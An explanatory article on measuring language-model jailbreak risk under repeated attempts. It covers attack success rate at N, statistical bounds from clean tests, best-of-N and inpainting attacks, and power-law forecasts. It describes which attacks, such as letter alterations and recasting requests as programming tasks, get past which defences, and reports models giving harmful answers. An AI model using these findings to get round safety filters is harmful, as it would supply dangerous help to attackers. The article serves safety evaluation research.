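# Repeated attempts and search as tests of language-model safety

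## What one test shows and what repeated attempts add

Large language models are programs, trained on large collections of text, that generate text in reply to written input. Developers train the models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude to refuse some requests, such as requests for help making a weapon. Testers check these refusals by sending a model a list of harmful requests and counting how many it answers. Many of these tests send each request only once, but a person using a released model can resend a refused request, reword it, or write a program that does either thousands of times. How often a model fails therefore depends partly on how many attempts people make, which a failure rate based on one attempt per request doesn't account for.

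### Why the same request gets different answers

A language model writes its response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The model computes a probability for every token it could produce next, and software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Each token changes the probabilities for the tokens after it, so a small early difference can grow. For example, a response that opens with an apology will usually go on to refuse, but one that opens with a heading may answer. The temperature setting controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most likely token, so in theory the response is the same every time.

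In practice it often varies even then. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from Thinking Machines, traces the main cause to the way servers batch many users' requests together. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions slightly alters the sum. That order changes with the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the graphics processors also matter, especially for models that reason at length before they answer.

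Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how this variation affects refusals. He sent 876 harmful requests to four small open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), 20 times each, across four temperatures and five random seeds. A language model labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests received more than one label. Some of this inconsistency is not a safety failure. When Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal, the average share of requests with more than one label fell from 24.9% to 11.4%, and the labelling model sometimes gave different labels to identical responses. In one of the models, much of the inconsistency came from requests for copyrighted text, where it is less clear what counts as harmful.

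For that model, Llama 3.1 8B, a single response matched the majority label of all 20 responses 92.5% of the time. The majority label matters little to an attacker, who can keep asking. If the model refuses a request 19 times out of 20, the majority label is "refusal", but a persistent attacker still gets an answer. Larsen found at least one full compliance in 454 pairs of a request and a model, about 13% of the total. The median expected number of attempts to get one was two. Twenty responses will usually miss rare failures, though. A request that works once in a thousand attempts would show no success in 20 attempts about 98% of the time.

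### Terms

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them against the wishes of its user or developer. The taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency, NIST (2025), similarly lists jailbreaks as a kind of direct prompting attack and indirect prompt injection as a separate class. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its failures. Safeguards are all the measures meant to keep a user from getting a harmful result, including the model's training, filters, rate limits and account bans.

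An attempt is one input sent to the tested model and the response to it. A judge then decides whether the response counts as a failure. The judge can be a person, a program that looks for phrases of refusal, or another language model working from written criteria. Attack success rate at N, written ASR@N, is the share of test requests for which at least one of N attempts produces a failure. It counts requests, not responses, so a request that the model refuses 99 times and answers once is a successful attack at N = 100.

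In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests, with the wording unchanged, to Llama 2 7B, an older open-weight model from Meta. With one attempt per request, none succeeded. With 100 attempts at an ordinary temperature, the share of requests that succeeded at least once (ASR@100) was 50% when a language model judged the responses and 100% when the judge was a program that only searched for refusal phrases. Some responses were incoherent or unrelated to the request, which makes the lower figure more believable, but the experiment had no human labels to check either figure against.

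### The chance of at least one success

Let p be the single-attempt probability, the chance that one attempt at a given request produces the failure. The chance that the attempt comes to nothing is then 1 − p. Suppose that p stays the same and that the attempts are independent, so that the outcome of one has no bearing on the others. The chance that N attempts in a row all come to nothing is 1 − p multiplied by itself N times, or (1 − p)^N. In every other case at least one attempt succeeds, which gives

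P(at least one success in N attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

If p = 0.01, the model refuses a certain request 99 times in 100, and it is as likely to refuse on the ninetieth attempt as on the first. Ten attempts give an attacker a 9.6% chance of at least one success, and 69 attempts give an even chance. At 90 attempts, the example that Nguyen and colleagues use, the chance is about 60%.

| Single-attempt probability | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
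|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

While N is much smaller than 1/p, the chance of at least one success is roughly N times p, so ten times as many attempts carry roughly ten times the risk. The chance reaches about 63% when N equals 1/p, then gradually approaches 100%. If a developer makes p ten times smaller, an attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. How much protection that gives depends on what attempts cost and whether anyone notices them.

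The formula describes a single request, while ASR@N is an average over many requests that differ in difficulty, so the ASR@N curve can have a different shape. For example, Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* reports that prompt injection succeeds about 50% of the time when attackers get ten attempts. That figure would result if each attempt had a 6.7% chance of success against every target. It would also result if attacks always succeeded against half the targets and never against the rest, in which case an eleventh attempt would not help the attacker.

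### What a clean test rules out

The same reasoning gives an upper limit on p when a test finds no failures. A model that fails each attempt with probability p passes n independent trials with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. If the true rate were any higher, a test would find no failures less than one time in twenty, so statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound. (This does not mean that the rate has a 95% chance of lying below 3/n, which would require a prior view of how likely the various rates were.) *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the exact counts as 29 trials without a failure to bound the rate below 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%.

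The bound is known in medicine as the "rule of three". According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the medical literature first discussed it in 1975, and regulators call for it when a drug trial finds no cases of a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that finding no events does not show that a treatment is harmless, and that readers should ask how thoroughly the investigators looked.

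Together, the two calculations show that a clean test is weak evidence of safety against a persistent attacker. Three hundred clean trials are compatible with a 1% chance of success per attempt. At that rate, the chance of at least one success is about 60% in 90 attempts and about 95% in 300. At this level of confidence, a clean run of any length is compatible with a 95% chance of at least one failure in a second run of the same length. To bound the chance of any failure in 100 attempts below 5%, a tester would need about 5,800 clean trials.

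Even this bound rests on assumptions, which Kaur (2026) sets out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*: the trials are roughly independent, the judge applies one fixed rule, and the test inputs represent those the model will receive in use. The 3/n figure also requires the model, its settings and its safeguards to stay as they were during the test. Each assumption can fail in practice. Three hundred rewordings of one request provide less information than 300 separate requests. A judge that misses half of all failures doubles the bound, to 6/n. If testers try each of 300 requests once, the bound applies to the average failure rate, and one unusual request could still succeed every time. Representativeness is the hardest assumption to defend, because attackers deliberately choose inputs unlike those in the test.

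Kaur also calculates how far a clean result should shift a reader's belief. Her example is a test of 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench set. A clean result cuts the odds that the model's failure rate is 1% rather than 0.5% about fourteenfold, but it cuts the odds that the rate is 0.1% rather than 0.05% by less than a quarter. A test of ordinary size can thus provide useful evidence about common failures but very little about rare ones.

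### Three ways to look for failures

Kaur points out that a model's failure rate also depends on the testing method and the judge. Testing methods also differ in how they use test-time compute, which is the computation used to run a model rather than train it. Both attackers and defenders can use it.

The simplest method is to ask the same thing again. This takes no skill and relies entirely on the randomness of the model's output, so it doesn't help when a service gives exactly the same response every time.

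An attacker can also randomly vary the form of the request, as in the 2024 study *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*. This adds randomness in the input to the randomness in the output, and some forms may succeed where the plain request hardly ever would. As long as the attacker draws each form without regard to earlier results, the attempts at a given request remain independent and the formula still holds, with p now standing for the average chance of success across all the forms. Plain repetition and random variation are both kinds of best-of-N, in which the attacker makes N attempts without using the results of earlier ones and succeeds if any one works.

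Attempts are no longer independent when the search uses feedback. An adaptive attacker chooses each attempt using the results of earlier ones or knowledge of the defence. If the search works, p rises along the way, and 1 − (1 − p)^N understates the risk when calculated with the starting value of p. A static test cannot measure this rise because it sends every model the same fixed set of inputs. The number of attempts also becomes a poorer measure of effort because, as Nguyen and colleagues note, a count of responses leaves out helper models and other calculations.

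A clean result can be stronger evidence of safety when the tester gets feedback. Kaur describes a hypothetical red-teaming campaign that would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. If one such campaign finds nothing, that is as much evidence of safety as a clean run of roughly 4,400 prompts on a fixed test where the failure rate in question is 0.1%. The advantage comes from the gap between the two percentages. If a campaign would break both kinds of model 90% of the time, finding nothing would provide no evidence of safety.

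### From solving problems to finding failures

Repeated sampling comes from work on making models more useful. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had models try mathematics and programming problems up to 10,000 times each and measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one sample solved. Coverage is ASR@N with a correct solution in place of a failure. On SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real faults in software projects, an open-weight model solved 15.9% of the problems with one sample and 56% with 250, while the best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. Gemma 2B, a very small model, solved 0.02% of competitive programming problems with one sample and 7.1% with 10,000. But no model in the Pythia family, another group of small models, solved any of those problems in 10,000 samples.

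Brown and colleagues estimated coverage at various numbers of samples from one set of N samples per problem. They counted the C correct samples and calculated the chance that a random selection of k samples would include at least one of them. To get that chance, they divided the number of ways to choose k samples from the N − C wrong ones by the number of ways to choose k from all N, then subtracted the result from 1. The same calculation can use one long run of attempts on a harmful request to estimate the chance of at least one success in any shorter run.

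More samples helped only when there was a way to identify a correct one, such as automatic tests in programming. On a set of mathematics problems without such a checker, the share of problems with at least one correct sample rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.44% at 10,000, but the largest accuracy gain from selecting answers by majority vote or with a scoring model was from 40.50% to 41.41%. Attackers face a similar problem. They can easily recognise a refusal, but telling correct dangerous instructions from plausible but wrong ones may take expertise they lack.

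Huang and colleagues showed in 2023 that changing only the settings used to generate a response can expose vulnerabilities in a model.

Some current evaluations allow far more computation than these early experiments did. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave models 5 to 30 million tokens per run on tasks in software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. Two sets of cybersecurity runs had limits of 50 and 100 million tokens. By comparison, a usual budget on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert questions, is 64,000 tokens. In the non-cyber runs, models could submit up to 999 answers, and were told whether each was correct in one condition but not in another. Repeated submission improved results on all five non-cyber benchmarks, and on several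 the scores kept rising well past the usual budget. Newer models generally reached higher scores at large budgets, so a test with a small fixed budget may understate progress more with each generation. These tasks measure ability, not jailbreak rates, but the results show that a low score can reflect the token limit. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting performance as a curve over the computation used.

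Evidence about how safety failures increase with repeated attempts comes from several kinds of work. Controlled experiments vary the number of attempts or the amount of computation while holding the model fixed, and researchers use mathematical models to try to explain and extend the resulting curves. Measurement studies examine the judges and the counting rules. Forecasts estimate how often rare failures will occur in ordinary use, and tests of live products include filters and account bans that laboratory experiments may omit. Researchers also argue about what these results imply for deployed models.

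## Experiments with independent repeated attempts

Best-of-N attacks take their name from *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024). The experiment used 159 requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests for testing models. A program made small random changes to a request's spelling and capital letters, which people could still read, and sent the result to a model. It repeated this with newly altered versions until the model gave a harmful answer or the program had made 10,000 attempts.

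GPT-4o flagged possible successes, and the researchers then read every response it flagged. They counted a response as a success if it gave information relevant to the harmful request, even if the information was incomplete. The table shows the share of requests that succeeded at least once.

| Model | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 64% | 85% | 95% |
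| Claude 3 Opus | 66% | 85% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 74% | 89% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41% | 63% | 78% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18% | 42% | 64% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11% | 30% | 50% |

When the researchers sent each of the 159 requests once without changes, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful answer to one (0.6%) and Gemini 1.5 Pro to none. Developers have since replaced these models, so the percentages describe models from 2024.

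On the Claude and GPT models, between 53% and 71% of the requests that ever succeeded did so within 100 attempts. Hughes and colleagues put the cost of their run on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, including the judge, at about $14 for 100 attempts and $1,352 for 10,000. The 10,000 attempts cost roughly a hundred times as much as the first 100 and achieved a little less than twice the success rate.

Some of the figures are probably too low. The program stopped working on a request as soon as the judge flagged a response. If the researchers later overruled the judge, that request counted as a failure even though it hadn't had its full 10,000 attempts. Hughes and colleagues say this is why the curves for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 flatten at large N.

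Random variation also worked on pictures of text and on recorded speech. With up to 7,200 attempts per request, success rates ranged from 25% to 88% for images and from 59% to 87% for speech. Circuit breakers, a training method meant to interrupt harmful output from inside the model, reduced the success rate against Llama 3 8B from 94% to 52%. The rate for Cygnet, a Gray Swan service that adds undisclosed defences to circuit breakers, was 5% with 6,000 attempts, but rose to 67% after the researchers changed the general instructions sent with each request. In 90% of the responses that the judge marked as harmful, the defence took effect only after the model had given some harmful information.

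### Why altering the request helps

To find out how much the alterations mattered, Hughes and colleagues also sent each request 500 times unchanged. With 500 altered versions, the success rate reached 66% on GPT-4o, 57% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 23% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Those rates were 3.5 to 22 times the rates for plain repetition. Repeating an unaltered image never got a harmful answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

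Plain repetition works better against small open-weight models. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) sent each of 100 requests to Llama 3.1 8B 100 times unchanged and got harmful answers to 52 of them. Nguyen and colleagues found a similar rate, 50%, on the older Llama 2 7B. Randomly changing letters in the 100 requests raised the number that got harmful answers from 52 to 89.

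Temperature matters much less once the inputs vary. Repeating an unaltered request 500 times at temperature 0 barely raised the success rate on any model except Gemini 1.5 Pro. When the requests were altered, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced the final success rate by only 0.7 percentage points on Claude 3 Opus, but by 27.7 points on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Larsen found that refusal decisions flipped for 7.8% of requests at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1, and recommends temperature 0 for stable behaviour. Using temperature 0 may well stop a user from getting a harmful answer by pressing "retry", but it is weak protection against someone who also changes the spelling.

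An altered request that has worked once often fails when it is sent again. Hughes and colleagues sent each successful version another 100 times at temperature 1. Their preprint gives conflicting overall averages for how often these worked again (about 20% in one place and 30% in another), but its figures for individual models range from 15% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At temperature 0, versions tended to work either every time or never. The researchers found no link between particular alterations and the subject of a request, and the models could not distinguish successful versions from failed ones. They conclude that the attack exploits randomness and does not find inputs that work reliably.

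Chance in the model's output cannot be the whole explanation, however. If every version of a request were equally likely to succeed, a version that had worked once would do no better afterwards than a new one. For a request that took hundreds of attempts, the repeat rate would then usually be around 1% or less. The much higher repeat rates suggest that some versions are far more effective than others, and that a random search eventually finds them.

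In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) measured the two sources of randomness separately on open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. He created 100 altered versions of each request and drew 300 responses to each version, then ran a further test with 10,000 versions and one response to each. Versions of the same request differed in their chance of success. Biroli found that drawing several responses per version can reduce the computation an attack needs, whereas Hughes and colleagues had seen no benefit from it. Most of his experiments added noise to the model's internal representation of the request, which requires access to the model's parameters, but the same pattern held when he altered letters.

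### Forecasting a longer attack

Hughes and colleagues found that their results roughly followed a power law, a relation in which one quantity changes as a fixed power of another:

−log(ASR) = a × N^(−b)

Here a and b are constants fitted to each model. The left side is zero when every request has succeeded and grows as the success rate falls. With natural logarithms, its value for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 0.89 at 100 attempts, 0.47 at 1,000 and 0.25 at 10,000, so each tenfold increase in attempts roughly halves it. If that continued, 100,000 attempts would succeed on about 88% of requests.

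The researchers tested such forecasts by fitting the curve to the first 1,000 attempts and predicting the success rate at 10,000 attempts for text, or 7,200 for images and speech. The average error was 4.6 percentage points. The forecasts were accurate for models with low final success rates but consistently too low for models with high final rates.

The forecasts were wrong partly because the method counted requests that had not succeeded in the first 1,000 attempts as impossible, when some were only unlikely. Giving each of these requests a small chance of success cut the forecast error for GPT-4o from 5.0 to 3.3 points and for Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 3.3 to 0.9. But for image attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same correction produced forecasts that were too high by 32 and 26 points. The forecasts therefore depend on a guess about how likely these requests are to succeed.

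Hughes and colleagues suggest that the attack may eventually succeed on any request. Their forecasts extended to only ten times as many attempts as their data covered, which is too few to support that suggestion. Biroli also disputes the power law itself, because he finds that the exponent drifts as the number of attempts grows.

If a defence doubles the constant a and leaves b unchanged, an attacker needs 2^(1/b) times as many attempts to reach the same success rate, or about 12 times as many at the b fitted to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Lowering b would help more, because that multiple would grow with the success rate the attacker wanted. A reply in the LessWrong discussion *best of n jailbreaking* points out that circuit breakers changed the slope of the curve somewhat, whereas in earlier work on a different attack, training on examples of the attack did not.

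### The same requests are hard for different models

Hughes and colleagues ranked the requests by how many attempts each one took and compared the rankings between models. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was typically between 0.6 and 0.8. Repeat runs on GPT-4o mini with different random seeds correlated at 0.78 and 0.86, so rankings from two different models were almost as similar as rankings from two runs of the same model. Correlations with the model that used circuit breakers were lower, at 0.3 to 0.5, which suggests that this defence protects against different requests than ordinary training does.

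The ranking of requests by difficulty was more stable than the number of attempts each request needed, which often differed by several orders of magnitude between runs. The success rate after N attempts thus depends heavily on how many easy requests the test set contains, so two published rates are hard to compare unless the test sets match. The agreement in rankings between models also means that an attacker who fails with one model gains less from switching to another than if the models' failures were unrelated.

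### Attempts have to differ

Collecting 100 responses from a model does not guarantee 100 independent attempts. Zhang and colleagues discovered this through a mistake in their own experiment. One of their attacks recast each request as a programming task in a fixed way, so all 100 inputs for a request were identical. They had also set the tested model to temperature 0 with a fixed random seed. Every response was genuine and looked normal, but apart from small effects of how the server batches its work, the 100 responses were copies of one another. They changed the temperature to 1 and reran everything.

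To catch the error in future, they propose dividing the number of distinct responses to each request by the number of attempts, then taking the median over all requests. In their corrected main experiments, this median was between 0.97 and 1.00. A low value should prompt a closer look, but it does not always indicate the error, because a filter that blocks a request returns the same refusal text every time.

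A high value does not by itself validate a test, since a model can word the same refusal in a hundred ways. Zhang and colleagues also show that counting inputs does not reliably measure their variety. They compared random changes to letters with rewordings of the whole request, using the same number of distinct inputs for each. Rewordings got past one filter on 26 fewer requests than letter changes did, and past another on 33 more. Whether an input counts as a new attempt depends on which of its features the defence responds to.

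This explains the main result of *Depth, Not Breadth*. The experiment separately tested two things an attacker can change, the form of the request (plain text or a programming task) and whether the input varies between attempts. It used 100 HarmBench requests with 100 attempts each. One of the defences, SAGE, tells the model to assess a request before answering it in the same response. Another, LlamaGuard 3, is a separate model that blocks requests it classes as harmful. The table gives the number of requests, out of 100, on which Llama 3.1 8B failed at least once.

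| Form of the request | Input | No defence | SAGE | LlamaGuard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Same each time | 52 | 7 | 5 |
| Altered letters | Varied | 89 | 3 | 16 |
| Reworded | Varied | 69 | Not tested | 52 |
| Programming task | Same each time | 95 | 67 | 13 |
| Programming task | Varied | 99 | 74 | 57 |

Without a defence, altered letters and the programming task look almost equally effective. SAGE worked well against altered letters but failed against the programming task, and varying the task made no clear difference (the rise from 67 to 74 is within the margin of error). LlamaGuard 3 worked against the programming task when the wording was fixed but failed when it varied. A tester who tried only one of these attacks could conclude that either defence was strong, depending on the attack.

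LlamaGuard 3 always gives the same verdict for the same input, so an attacker whose request is blocked must change it to have another chance. With SAGE, the model generates a new assessment each time, so resending an identical request can produce a different verdict. When Zhang and colleagues removed this randomness by setting the temperature to 0, the number of requests that got past SAGE fell from 59 to 16 on Llama 3.1 8B and from 12 to 0 on Gemma 2 9B. Without a defense, the number fell proportionally far less, from 96 to 83 on Llama and from 97 to 74 on Gemma. Zhang and colleagues advise developers to screen requests in a separate step that always gives the same verdict for the same request, but they did not measure how much this would delay responses or how many harmless requests it would refuse.

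### Averages hide what a persistent attacker gets

A defence can stop nearly all attempts and still fail on many requests. On Gemma 2 9B, SAGE stopped 99.8% of individual attempts and LlamaGuard 3 stopped 95.6%, but within 100 attempts SAGE let 12 requests through at least once and LlamaGuard 3 let through 10. Another defence, SemanticSmooth, rewords the request several times and takes a majority vote. On two of the models, it cut the success rate per attempt from 50% to 33% but lowered the share of requests that succeeded within 100 attempts by only two and four percentage points.

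The opposite error is to apply the formula for independent attempts to an average success rate per attempt. The programming-task attack succeeded in 1.8% of attempts against SAGE on Qwen 2.5 7B. If every request had been equally vulnerable, 100 attempts on each would have broken about 83% of them. The observed figure was 22%, because a small group of requests accounted for most of the successes.

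*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports the share of attempts that succeed, where a success requires four votes from a panel of five judges. One-shot persuasion, which uses no feedback, succeeded in 0.42% of attempts on Claude Fable 5, 3.00% on Opus 4.8 and 7.63% on Fable 5.1. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the chance of at least one success in 100 would be 34% for Fable 5 and 95% for Opus 4.8. These are upper limits because requests differ in difficulty, and the true figures could be much lower. The higher rate on Fable 5.1 shows that a newer model can be easier to break with a simple attack than the one before it.

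### Newer models and better guesses

The final version of the original experiment's paper, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2025), adds that best-of-N is similarly effective against o1, an early model trained to reason before it answers. Results are lower on GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *Diffusion LLMs for Adversarial Attack Generation* reports that random alterations succeeded on 13% of harmful goals and an attack called inpainting succeeded on 53%. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) attributes the 53% figure to 100 attempts.

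Inpainting also makes repeated independent attempts, but they are better chosen. A second language model proposes requests that would plausibly lead to a harmful answer, and the attacker tries them. *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) compares inpainting with best-of-N on six small open-weight models. Both attacks succeeded on every request against three ordinary models. Against three versions of Llama 3 8B with extra safety training, best-of-N succeeded on 77%, 6% and 2% of requests, and inpainting on 100%, 98% and 88%.

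A best-of-N success proves that a failure exists and that an attacker can reach it by chance, without skill or access to the model's internals. A low success rate is much weaker evidence of safety, because random spelling changes are only one way to generate attempts. Testing the most resistant of those Llama models with random alterations alone would have shown a 2% success rate and missed the 88% rate.

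Even a modest improvement in the starting point can save many attempts. Hughes and colleagues combined random alterations with a fixed opening text that, used alone, succeeded on only 6.3% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The combination needed 218 attempts to reach the success rate that random alterations alone reached in 6,000. The benefit of repetition also depends on the attack. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), the success rate of an attack labelled adaptive on Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 12% on the first attempt to 44% within the maximum number of attempts allowed, while three other attacks ended at 5% or below.

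### Success and harm

None of these percentages measures harm. Hughes and colleagues counted partial information as a success, though they describe most of the successful responses as comprehensive. Zhang and colleagues had the judge regrade their successes against SAGE, counting only responses that gave specific, usable detail. The count fell from 67 requests to 24 on Llama 3.1 8B, from 22 to 8 on Qwen 2.5 7B, and from 15 to 1 on Gemma 2 9B. These stricter counts are minimums, because the judge regraded only responses it had already scored as successes. The judge also assessed only the text, and neither experiment tested whether the instructions would work or whether a person who could not already find the information elsewhere would be able to use them.

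## Mathematical models of how success grows with attempts

If each attempt at a request succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all N attempts fail is (1 − p)^N, which falls exponentially as N grows. The average of this chance over many requests falls much more slowly. In the best-of-N experiment by Hughes and colleagues, the average roughly followed a power law for most models.

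In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) asked how a power law can come from a process that is exponential for each request. They reanalysed the results of that experiment, along with attempts by the Pythia models at 128 mathematics problems. The curve for each request or problem was exponential, as the formula predicts. Only the averages followed a power law, so it had to come from how p differs from one request to the next.

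### An example with three requests

Suppose a test contains three requests, with success probabilities of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.0001 per attempt. The table gives each request's chance of at least one success in N attempts, and the average of the three, which is the expected ASR@N.

| Request | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.1 | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
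| p = 0.01 | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| p = 0.0001 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| Average (ASR@N) | 3.7% | 25% | 55% | 70% | 88% |

The average rises gradually because the steep rise comes at a different number of attempts for each request. The easiest request accounts for most of the rise up to 10 attempts, the middle one for most of the rise from 10 to 1,000, and the hardest for nearly all of the rest.

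As in the tests of SAGE, applying the formula to the average p (here 3.7%) overstates the success rate, giving about 98% at 100 attempts instead of 55%. The easiest request accounts for most of the average p, but the failure rate after many attempts depends on the hardest one.

With only three requests, the slow rise in the average success rate ends after about 1,000 attempts. By then, nearly all remaining failures come from the hardest request, so the average approaches 100% exponentially and is above 99.99% at 100,000 attempts. A power law continues only if there are always harder requests that have not yet succeeded.

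### How many hard requests a power law needs

After N attempts, a request has almost certainly succeeded if its per-attempt success probability p is well above 1/N, and almost certainly has not if p is well below 1/N. The share of requests on which no attempt has worked (1 − ASR@N) is therefore close to the share with p below 1/N. The shape of the curve of ASR@N against N depends on how many requests have p below each small value.

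Suppose that near zero the density of p (the share of requests per unit of p) is proportional to p^(b − 1), for some b greater than zero. Adding up the density from 0 to x gives a share proportional to x^b. Putting x = 1/N makes that share proportional to N^(−b), which is a power law. The full calculation weights each request by its chance of no success, (1 − p)^N, which is close to e^(−Np) when p is small. If the density is C × p^(b − 1), the unbroken share at large N comes to

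1 − ASR@N ≈ C × Γ(b) × N^(−b)

where Γ(b), the gamma function, is a fixed number for any given b.

Schaeffer and colleagues proved this result. They also proved that its converse holds under mild conditions: if the average follows a power law with exponent b at large N, the density of p near zero must be proportional to p^(b − 1). They state both results for −log(ASR@N), which Hughes and colleagues plotted. This quantity nearly equals the unbroken share when that share is small.

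When b = 1, the density is flat near p = 0, and ten times as many attempts leave a tenth as many requests unbroken. When b is below 1, the density rises as p approaches zero. The curve for Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an exponent of about 0.28. If the power law holds, about half of the requests below any small value of p are also below a tenth of that value.

Llama 3 8B was the exception in the data because its average curve fell faster than any power law, although the curve for each request was still exponential. The theorem explains this exception too. The attack succeeded on every request within the allowed number of attempts, so the test contained no requests with a very small p to slow the average's fall.

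It doesn't explain why p should have this distribution. Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that benchmark designers deliberately include tasks of varied difficulty, and that researchers are more likely to pursue and publish tidy patterns such as power laws. Neither reason has to do with how language models work. A tester who deleted the hardest tenth of the requests could turn a power law into a much faster decline without changing the model. The exponent depends on the model, attack, judge and list of requests together, so it is risky to quote it as a property of the model alone.

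### Forecasting from the distribution

Based on the theorem, a tester can forecast by estimating the distribution of p and calculating the curve from it, instead of extending the averaged curve. However, small values of p are hard to estimate from small samples. In 1,000 attempts, requests with p = 0.0001 and p = 0.00001 will both usually show no success. The data show only how many such requests there are, so the method of Schaeffer and colleagues chooses a distribution whose share below 1/(number of attempts) matches the share of requests that never succeeded.

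On simulated data with a known exponent, this method had about a tenth of the relative error of the usual method, which fits a straight line to the curve on logarithmic axes. The usual method needed roughly 100 to 10,000 times as much computation to reach the same accuracy. The true exponent is unknown for real data, so the researchers could only compare the methods with each other. The two methods' estimates agreed more closely for the mathematics problems than for the jailbreaks.

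Several of the same researchers later criticised both methods. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* that a straight-line fit assumes independent points with equal uncertainty. The points on an ASR@N curve are neither independent nor equally uncertain, because a tester calculates them all from the same attempts. The early part of the curve can also mislead. Suppose that the unbroken share is A/N^α + B/N^β, where A is much larger than B and α is larger than β. The first term dominates in a short test, so the exponent looks like α, but as N grows that term shrinks faster than the second and the exponent falls towards β. A developer who extended the early line would therefore underestimate the unbroken share at large N. In some tests, straight-line fits predicted success rates above 100%.

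The method of Schaeffer and colleagues did better than that, but it consistently underestimated success at large N. Kazdan and colleagues attribute this to its sorting of requests into bins by observed success rate. Their replacement fits a distribution directly to the counts of successes and attempts for each request. It also uses more of the sampling budget on the requests with the fewest successes, because knowing whether an easy request has p = 0.25 or p = 0.75 barely helps predict the curve at large N.

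They tested all three methods on programming problems, mathematics problems and harmful requests, using existing data with 10,000 attempts at each. Their own method's forecasts, for up to 1,000 attempts, came closest to the measured rates. But the data could not show values of p below about 1 in 10,000, and they note that developers need forecasts for several orders of magnitude more attempts. The method also assumes that p stays fixed, so it does not cover attackers who learn from earlier attempts.

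### A formula for larger numbers of attempts

The distribution that Kazdan and colleagues fit is a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Near zero its density is proportional to p^(α − 1), so α takes the place of b in the theorem. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use the same distribution in a forecasting method called SABER. At large N, it gives

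1 − ASR@N ≈ [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

The constant in square brackets depends on β, which is awkward to estimate. A tester who has already measured the success rate at some smaller number of attempts, n, can avoid it. Dividing the formula at N by the formula at n cancels the constant and leaves

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

Suppose attacks have succeeded on 60% of requests after 100 attempts, so 40% remain. If α = 0.4, making ten times as many attempts multiplies the remaining share by 0.1^0.4, or about 0.40. That leaves 16%, so ASR@1000 is 84%. If α = 0.1, the multiplier is 0.79 and ASR@1000 is 68%. Two systems with identical results at 100 attempts can therefore differ by 16 percentage points at 1,000.

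The same formula can estimate how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a target. Starting again from 60% at 100 attempts, reaching 95% takes about 18,000 attempts when α = 0.4 and over 100 billion when α = 0.1. (One passage in the paper states that a small α means fast growth in risk, but its formula implies the opposite.)

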